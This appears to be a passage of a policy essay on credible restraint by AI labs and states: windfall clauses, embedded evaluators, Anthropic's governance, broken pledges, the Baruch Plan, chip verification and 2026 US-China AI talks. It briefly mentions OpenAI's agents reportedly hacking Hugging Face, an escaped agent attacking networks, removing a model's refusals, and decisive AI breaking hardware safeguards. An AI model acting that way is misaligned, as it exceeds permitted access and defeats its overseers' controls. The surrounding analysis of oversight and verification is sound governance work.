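A company can also make its victory less frightening by promising to share the profits. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a *windfall clause*, a binding contract requiring an AI company to give away part of its profits if they became enormous relative to the world economy. Suppose the company owes 20 per cent of any profits above 1 per cent of world output. In a year when the world produces $110 trillion, a company with profits of $3 trillion would owe 20 per cent of $1.9 trillion, or $380 billion. A company with profits of $100 billion would owe nothing, so signing now costs little.

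In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the clause lowers enmity. If a competitor values a company's safe victory at 0.4, and a believable share of the profits raises that to 0.6, the competitor's enmity falls from 0.6 to 0.4. In the earlier example, competitors chose haste over caution whenever enmity was above two thirds, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.6 would be enough to make them careful. A share of the profits would lower enmity less for a government that fears for its independence. A company could also move its profits elsewhere, and one with decisive AI could ignore the court. No leading lab has signed a windfall clause.

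In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their money, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit parent. The restructuring in 2025 removed the cap and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value grew at least tenfold. Sam Altman said the cap had made sense when a single AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. If he is right, the cap mattered less than people thought, but OpenAI will have dropped it just before it was needed if one company does pull far ahead.

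A similar clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison reports that the clause ended in April 2026. The two companies were free to drop it because nobody else was a party to the contract. A windfall clause would be harder to undo if it gave a charity or an international body the right to sue to enforce it.

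### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company permanently. Nolan (2026) reported the promise in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, alongside Amodei's call for a slower pace. The evaluators will check that Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess models during training. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they will get roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. The evaluators will also monitor how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power.

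OpenAI followed in November. The arrangements differ in what the evaluators may publish:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | Details on 15 October 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
| **Evaluators** | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems; others with less access | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| **Access** | Like an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
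| **Company's power over reports** | Can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Redacted reports raise the same problem as Coe and Vaynman's inspections. A reader can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something worse, and a delay of a few months could matter a great deal when AI is changing quickly. But the evaluators know what the company removed, and they can resign. If Anthropic expelled METR, people would hear about it within days and draw their own conclusions. Breaches of most of the other promises would be harder to see.

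Anthropic has compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, though bank examiners have legal authority and a bank can't remove them. Amodei wants legislation that would make evaluators compulsory, which would mean that he and his successors could no longer decide whether to have them.

The evaluators could also fill a gap in the companies' promises about power. No published evidence so far shows that evaluators check what a company plans to do with decisive AI. They could test whether the company's internal models still refuse to help its own leaders seize power, and whether anyone has secretly trained a model to obey a small group. A foreign government might not believe American evaluators, but American competitors and officials probably would.

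### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has also tried to restrain itself through its ownership structure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock, elects a majority of the board. When the company filed to go public in October 2026, Fortune reported that its seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. They have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote.

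This protects Anthropic's promises from its shareholders. Investors who wanted to cancel the six-week delay couldn't outvote the founders or elect a board to do it for them. But it doesn't protect anyone from the founders and trustees. A competitor who fears that Anthropic will abuse decisive AI learns that the decision would rest with a few people, who seem conscientious now but may not always be.

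Both layers can end. The founders lose their special vote if their number in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' agreement. If a similar rule still applies, the founders could block such a change but would need other shareholders' votes to pass one.

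Formal power may also fail in a crisis. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal right to dismiss Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he was reinstated and most of the board had left. Anthropic's trustees could face the same pressure, with far more money at stake. A board will probably fail to remove a leader if the value of employees' shares depends on that person.

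### Promises that companies weakened or missed

Anthropic's rewritten policy and OpenAI's vanished profit cap are not isolated cases:

| Commitment | What happened | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018: no AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms | Removed in February 2025 | Global competition for AI leadership, in which democracies should lead |
| OpenAI, 2023: a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far would go to aligning superintelligence over four years | The team disbanded in 2024, and former staff told Fortune that it never received that much | It would spread the work across its research groups |
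| Google, 2024: publish information about the risks of its most advanced models | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 weeks before its safety report | The first release was experimental |
| OpenAI, 2023: strict safeguards for high-risk models | In 2025 it reserved the right to relax them if a competitor released such a model without comparable ones | It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would say so publicly |

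OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from the description of its mission in its latest tax filing, though every earlier filing had included it (Fortune, 2026). A mission statement doesn't commit a company to much, but the change was probably deliberate.

A safety report that arrives a few weeks late does much less damage than an abandoned weapons pledge. Rivals worry most about how often companies use competition as an excuse, because competition will be fiercest when somebody is close to decisive AI. A promise that companies keep only until it puts them at a disadvantage will not protect rivals then. Google's reversal matters especially to foreign governments because it concerned the use of AI against people and the stated reason was that democracies needed to win.

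Companies should still be free to correct mistakes. Altman's principles include a promise to be open about when, how and why they change, and he points out that OpenAI once worried too much about releasing GPT-2, which was weak by later standards. A commitment that allowed changes only after six months' public notice would let companies correct such mistakes and give competitors time to respond before a change took effect.

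### Whether rivals respond

Amodei thinks good practices spread through competition for staff. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in, which would give the other company a false impression. He adds that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when that puts it at a disadvantage. Amodei's account is hard to check, since only the recruits and the rejected companies know what was said.

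The order of events gives his theory some support. Within eight months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks. OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators two months after Anthropic promised them. But by then OpenAI had its own reasons to want outside checks, because its agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer. The White House had also recommended similar steps to the industry. Anthropic may have made the idea respectable without causing OpenAI to act.

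The exchange over perplexity is better evidence. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores in November, though he wrote that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who thanked OpenAI and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Less than two weeks later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and said he was responding in kind. One lab took a small risk and another reciprocated, much as Kydd's theory recommends. The figures were useful to competitors, but neither lab gave up any ability to build or use powerful AI.

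Companies' responses to one another can also weaken restraint. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's work within hours of Anthropic losing it, and OpenAI's 2025 rule about relaxing safeguards would let one careless lab lower the standard for everyone. So companies do watch and copy one another, but there is no public example of a lab giving up a large advantage because a competitor had promised restraint.

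### The commitments compared

The table rates each commitment by how much it should lower a competitor's fear of what the company would do with powerful AI.

| Commitment | Can outsiders see a breach? | What does a breach cost? | Who can change it? | Would it bind a company with decisive AI? | Reassurance now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter clause on helping a safer rival | Hardly, since OpenAI judges whether it applies | Some reputation | OpenAI, with two attorneys general watching | It wouldn't apply, because no rival would be ahead | Little |
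| Offers to slow down or pause | Only if labs can monitor one another | Little, as the terms are vague | Whoever made the offer | No | Little |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Not until they have numbers and a checker | Nothing yet | The labs that agree to them | Only by stopping it from getting that far | Little so far |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Its evaluators probably could | Some reputation | Anthropic | No | Little |
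| Model specifications that forbid helping anyone seize power | In public models, but not in internal ones | Reputation and probably staff | The developer, by rewriting the text or retraining the model | Only if the model refused and nobody retrained it | Some |
| A windfall clause | Yes, if the accounts are honest | Damages in court | The parties to the contract | Only while courts are stronger than the company | Some, if a lab signed one |
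| Embedded evaluators | Yes, especially if the company expels them | Considerable reputation | The company, unless a law requires them | No, but they could raise the alarm beforehand | The most |
| Anthropic's trust and founders' vote | Formal changes, yes; informal pressure, no | Public conflict and possible lawsuits | Depends on the amendment rules; the founders' vote can also lapse | Only if the people in control wanted it to | Some |

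## Commitments by states and how rivals could check them

Governments can fine or take over AI companies that break their promises, but nobody can do that to a great power. When a great power promises restraint, a rival has to consider what it can check for itself and what the other government would lose by cheating. American leaders faced this problem after 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs.

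### The atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan

The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union in those four years, but Stalin could hardly have been sure that it wouldn't. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued in a memo that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country it didn't fully trust before they became a threat. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, President Truman sent Britain B-29s, the type of bomber used on Hiroshima, though these weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb within weeks of Hiroshima, and American restraint didn't persuade him to slow it down.

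The United States did offer to give up its monopoly. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and every dangerous atomic plant, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The steps would come in this order:

1. Countries would accept the treaty, including the punishments.
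2. The authority would survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, and start inspections.
3. It would take over the mines and plants.
4. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and share what it knew.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Every country would destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, governments would work out the controls separately, and the veto would stay. Each side wanted the other to take the most dangerous step first. Under Baruch's plan, inspectors would map Soviet mines and factories while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would disarm without knowing what the Soviet Union was building. American engineers would also still know how to make a bomb after disarming, whereas the treaty would stop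 Soviet engineers from learning.

In December 1946 a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. Putting its steps in a fairer order might not have saved it, because Stalin wanted a bomb and his spies at Los Alamos had already given him much of the design.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from these years that ambitious plans for international control can win broad support when a technology seems dangerous enough. But that support could be shallow and even cynical, since some people backed the plan for reasons other than wanting it to succeed. They also think that secrecy probably did harm and that policymakers mostly improvised, without a grand strategy. An international AI authority is therefore conceivable,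 but a government's support for one isn't good evidence that it would accept the burdens.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Inspectors can count uranium mines, but they can't easily count copies of a trained model, which fits on a few disks. The nearest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chip, which only a few factories can make. The American government owned the bomb, whereas companies own today's AI and sell it throughout the economy, so an authority that took over AI would also take over a large part of everyday business. Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked, while experts still disagree about whether decisive AI is possible.

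The American nuclear monopoly was not decisive either, because the United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, too few to force its terms on a country as large as the Soviet Union. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a country would do if it could win at little risk.

### Measures that need no new technology

Patell and Guest list measures an American government could take to convince rivals of its restraint. They don't expect any one measure to be enough, so they suggest combining several.

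Diplomacy is the easiest option. If American officials emphasise the same peaceful goals for years, rivals gain some evidence about what the government wants, and each new administration can renew the assurances. Regular meetings also help Washington learn whether anyone believes these assurances and whether a rival is considering an attack. The main weakness is that assurances require no sacrifice, so an aggressive government would offer the same ones. Patell and Guest also suggest appointing people with a record of caution about using force to oversee the most sensitive weapons, though the next president can replace those appointees.

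Another option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications. The United States has already pledged to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. An AI model trained to follow the same principle would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government. The United States could make this commitment more credible by changing the specification only in public, auditing any removal of the principle and limiting access to models without it.

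No developer can yet make a model reliably refuse to design weapons, and a government could retrain a model as easily as a company could. A model that does refuse may still invent a better ocean sensor for biologists, which the navy can then use to find submarines. It may also help build a successor that lacks the principle of refusing. Training each model to build only successors that share its principles might prevent this, but nobody knows how to do that, and it would make mistakes in those principles very hard to correct.

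American policy is currently moving in the other direction. In January 2026 the Pentagon demanded that its suppliers permit "any lawful use" of their models. A government that wanted models to refuse certain orders would not have done that. The United States could still add a narrow rule about sovereignty to its own systems, but foreign officials would reasonably ask why it had punished Anthropic for insisting on limits.

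### Secret weapons and the powers of Congress

The weapons a rival would fear most would probably belong to Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's system for protecting its most sensitive projects. For some of these programs, the defence secretary can restrict information to a few people on each relevant congressional committee. Patell and Guest suggest removing this power for weapons that AI helped to develop. The Pentagon could also declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression, and send the official who oversees its policy to explain the rules abroad.

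A foreign government still couldn't read the reports Congress received. New rules for AI-designed weapons might also make that government think such weapons were close, which would add to the fear the rules were meant to reduce. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk because the rules would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

Congress could also make it harder for a president to strike first. The Constitution gives it the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without its approval. Under the War Powers Resolution, they must report to Congress within 48 hours of using force and stop within 60 days unless it approves. The Obama administration argued that its 2011 air campaign in Libya didn't amount to "hostilities", so the 60-day limit didn't apply. The Trump administration said it didn't need approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in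 2025.

A law requiring the president to consult Congress before attacking another state would give opponents a chance to object and make a broken promise more embarrassing. It would need careful drafting to cover AI-enabled strikes, which might last an hour and involve no soldiers in combat. A 2014 bill that never passed would have required consultation before a significant armed conflict, which it defined as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week.

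Covert action is harder still to control. The president must normally tell the intelligence committees before it begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight senior members of Congress. If the president gives no prior notice, the law requires a report only "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest propose replacing that phrase with a deadline and informing more committees when an operation might amount to using force.

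Even a well-drafted law depends on Congress wanting to stop the president. If both parties believed the United States could remove a dangerous rival with little harm to itself, a vote might merely make the attack legal. The law would be more useful against a small group acting in secret, because it would require more people to learn of the plan beforehand, and one of them might object or leak it.

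### Chips abroad, restrained weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to adopt their more speculative measures today. These measures are meant to punish an aggressive leader or physically stop it.

A deposit secures a promise only while someone else holds it. If the United States got its money back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest putting many AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. American companies would keep using the chips remotely, so the deposit could stay there indefinitely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

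The main weakness is that a country with decisive AI might be able to recover the chips by force. In the earlier game, an aggressive leader gained 100 from dominance. Suppose it would also lose 120 if the host destroyed its chips. The threat would then deter it only if the host had more than an 83 per cent chance of destroying them in time. At 75 per cent, the expected loss is 90, so the leader would still attack. A host willing to act against the United States might also seize the chips over an unrelated quarrel or let a rival copy the models on them. American companies already run data centres abroad, but mainly in friendly countries, which would be the least likely to destroy the chips.

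*Active shields* are weapons that work only under certain conditions, such as an attack by the other side. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the idea in 1987. A missile might switch itself off on entering a rival's airspace, or a drone might stay locked until its sensors detect an invasion. Rivals would need to know that the lock was real, that most of the arsenal had one, and that no unlocked replacements existed. The system would also need sensors that neither side could fool. A location limit is easier to make reliable than a rule about who attacked first, because the weapon only has to detect its own position.

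As Jervis's view of interceptors implies, though, a weapon that only responds to attacks isn't always defensive. An interceptor that fires only at incoming missiles would still be following that rule if it shot down missiles that a victim launched in retaliation for an American first strike. To prevent this, the lock would have to distinguish retaliation from aggression, which is far harder than detecting a missile.

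Automatic penalties would punish the United States for a first strike without needing its agreement at the time. If sensors detected a strike, a mechanism would cut the power to American military data centres or lock other important assets. But a rival could fake the evidence of a strike to disarm the United States, and the United States could build new systems outside the mechanism.

Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Any participant could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. The sanctions formally returned the next month, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Governments can refuse to enforce even a formally automatic penalty, which is why the proposal for AI relies on machines. However,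 people would still control the machines' sensors and power supply, and an aggressive leader would have good reason to disable them before acting.

### Does reassurance concede too much?

Other researchers discussed similar ideas in 2026, including Lonergan and Jensen at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the RAND researchers whose resilience plans are described above. Mazarr proposed the most specific promise among these ideas, that states not attack each other's AI projects. A missile strike would be a clear violation, but sabotage that looked like a software fault might not be.

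Patell and Guest argue that the purpose of giving up some advantage over an adversary is to protect the United States, since even a war that it won would do it extreme harm. They are responding to an objection some Americans would raise, that their country shouldn't give up any advantage to comfort an adversary. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations stable rather than to improve its chances of winning a war.

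Their reply is convincing for measures with small downsides and less so for those with large ones. Suppose a war would do the United States 100 units of harm and a set of measures would cut its probability from 3 to 1 per cent. The measures would then prevent 2 units of expected harm. Tighter reporting to Congress probably does less harm than that, while handing a large share of the country's chips to a foreign host probably does more. If the chance of war rose to 30 per cent and the same measures cut it to 10, they would prevent 20 units. The case for the drastic measures is weak today because neither government seems close to attacking, though some of them would take years to prepare.

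A more serious difficulty is limiting what is promised, because a rival that learns it can obtain commitments by threatening war may demand more of them. Patell and Guest want researchers to look for mechanisms suited to narrow promises, such as respect for sovereignty. Even that promise is ambiguous over Taiwan, which China regards as part of its territory. If the United States used AI to defeat a Chinese invasion, it would say it was defending a partner, while Chinese leaders might say it had violated their sovereignty and endangered their rule.

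### Proving what an AI can do and that no other exists

For most of these promises, rivals would need *verification*, a way to check that the other side is keeping an agreement. To verify a promise about AI, they would have to establish that the systems they know about can't or won't help with conquest, and that there are no powerful systems they don't know about.

Inspectors could check a known system by asking it to plan attacks and seeing whether it refuses or fails. They would also have to confirm that the military runs the version they tested and hasn't retrained it since. Such tests expose secrets, so inspection again conflicts with security. To rule out hidden systems, inspectors would have to account for most of a country's advanced chips, because they can't search every building.

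Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of checks for work that uses thousands of high-end chips:

| Layer | What it would do | A likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Let a chip report what it has been running | Older chips lack them, and an owner might find a flaw |
| Devices on network cables | Record traffic between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work | They cover only data centres that inspectors know about |
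| Physical sensors | Measure signs of activity, such as power use | The readings give only a rough picture |
| Whistleblower programmes | Give staff a safe way to report cheating | People may not trust the protection, especially in a dictatorship |
| Interviews | Let inspectors question engineers | Governments can coach or frighten them |
| Intelligence gathering | Find people or messages that reveal a secret project | Spies may be unable to share their evidence |

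Several imperfect layers of verification can be much better than one. Suppose there are six, each with a 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret project in a given year. If the layers are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent. A government that initially puts the chance that its rival has a secret project at 20 per cent would lower that estimate to 3 per cent after a year in which no layer found anything. If the rival could defeat three layers with the same trick, such as keeping the whole project off the chip register, the chance of detection would fall to 66 per cent, and the government's estimate after a year without findings would be about 8 per cent.

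The limit to large projects matters because a government could break some promises without using thousands of chips. For example, it could train a model under full inspection, then copy it and remove the copy's refusals on a much smaller cluster. The six layers are therefore better suited to an agreement about who trains the most powerful models than to one about how a government uses a model it already has. However, running a model on the scale needed to fight a war might still take enough chips for inspectors to notice.

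Baker and colleagues believe states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI in this way. But some of the devices have yet to be built or tested against determined attackers, and the system would need safeguards against abuse by the people running it.

### Guarantees built into chips

The most ambitious hardware proposal is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would have a second processor that could prove what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules, which countries could update later. A sealed enclosure would disable the device if anyone tampered with it. In principle, such chips could block any model that had not passed certain tests, even if a government owned the chips.

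Every country would have to trust the design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes three ways to achieve this. Countries could review an existing design, develop a new one together and justify each choice, or build two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device whenever the two disagree. With two processors, the United States and China would each need to trust only their own processor and the enclosure around both. Duplicating parts might raise the cost of the security from perhaps 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

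International staff would also watch the factories, keep a register of chips and data centres, and assign finished devices to customers at random. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one device in a thousand in detail. This would have a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a single altered device, but a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 and a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 3,000. The check therefore protects well against a secret training project, which needs many chips, but poorly against theft of a powerful model, for which Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device may be enough.

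Readiness is a bigger obstacle. According to Patell and Guest, a 2025 companion report by Petrie and colleagues estimated that flexHEGs might take "several years" to develop. That estimate comes from the technology's main advocates and assumes that someone pays for the work. Aarne and Petrie expect that countries could expand a basic version of the surrounding oversight fairly quickly, but countries would also have to register or limit the powerful chips already in use. If powerful AI arrives within two or three years, hardware guarantees will probably come too late, but interviews, whistleblowers and simpler monitoring devices might be ready in time.

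The guarantee would also have to hold against the AI it was meant to restrain. A country with decisive AI would have much better tools than Mythos Preview for finding a flaw in the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc design the enclosures for the other's chips, which would help because neither could plant a weakness in the enclosures around its own chips. But nobody can test an enclosure against an attacker that doesn't exist yet. Hardware guarantees could be used more safely to keep a country from gaining a decisive advantage than to restrain a country that already has one.

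### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China began talking about AI in 2026 without any of these mechanisms. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in May to start official talks, which the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described as the first on AI under Trump. The first public results came after Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

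The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American text doesn't commit anyone to discussing systems far beyond human ability. The American text promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

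Both texts also included a promise of a channel for communicating about AI incidents. This could be useful if, for example, an escaped AI agent attacked Chinese networks from American computers and Beijing had to decide within hours whether Washington was responsible. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. A channel also works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

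The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention AI in military decisions, whether the dialogue had met, or whether the incident channel was working.

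The military commitment comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Xi may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, but China's own account of the meeting doesn't mention the promise, so it would be hard to hold China to it. The United States could also later say that Bessent had spoken imprecisely.

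Human control also doesn't guarantee restraint. A president who personally ordered an AI-enabled strike on China's nuclear forces would be keeping the promise Bessent described. The promise reduces the danger that a machine will start a war by mistake, which both countries have reason to fear, but neither can infer from it what the other's leaders would do with a decisive advantage.

| Step | Where it appears | What it signals about intended use | What it leaves open |
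|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments' September texts | Each is willing to hear the other's worries | Whether they will discuss military plans or a decisive advantage |
| Incident channel | Both governments' September texts | Neither wants an accident to become a war | Which incidents count, and who must report them |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | China's September list, as something to conclude "as soon as possible" | The armed forces want to avoid misunderstandings | Whether it will cover AI, and when they will sign it |
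| AI to stay under human control | China's November account, as Xi's words | China says it wants to prevent loss of control | What control means, and what the people in control may order |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview, but not China's account | The United States, at least, says machines shouldn't decide alone | Which decisions, how much human judgment, and how anyone would check |

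Each government gave up very little by taking these steps, so an aggressive government could have taken them too. Other actions around the November summit suggested continued rivalry. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

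The leaders could easily put the military understanding in writing, and there is a precedent. In November 2024, the White House published a summary of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that included their agreement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covered only one decision, but officials and journalists could quote it back to either government. A joint text could extend it to attacks on the other side's nuclear forces and command networks. No one could fully verify compliance, but the text would at least name the use of AI that each country has most reason to fear, and each would learn something if the other refused to sign.
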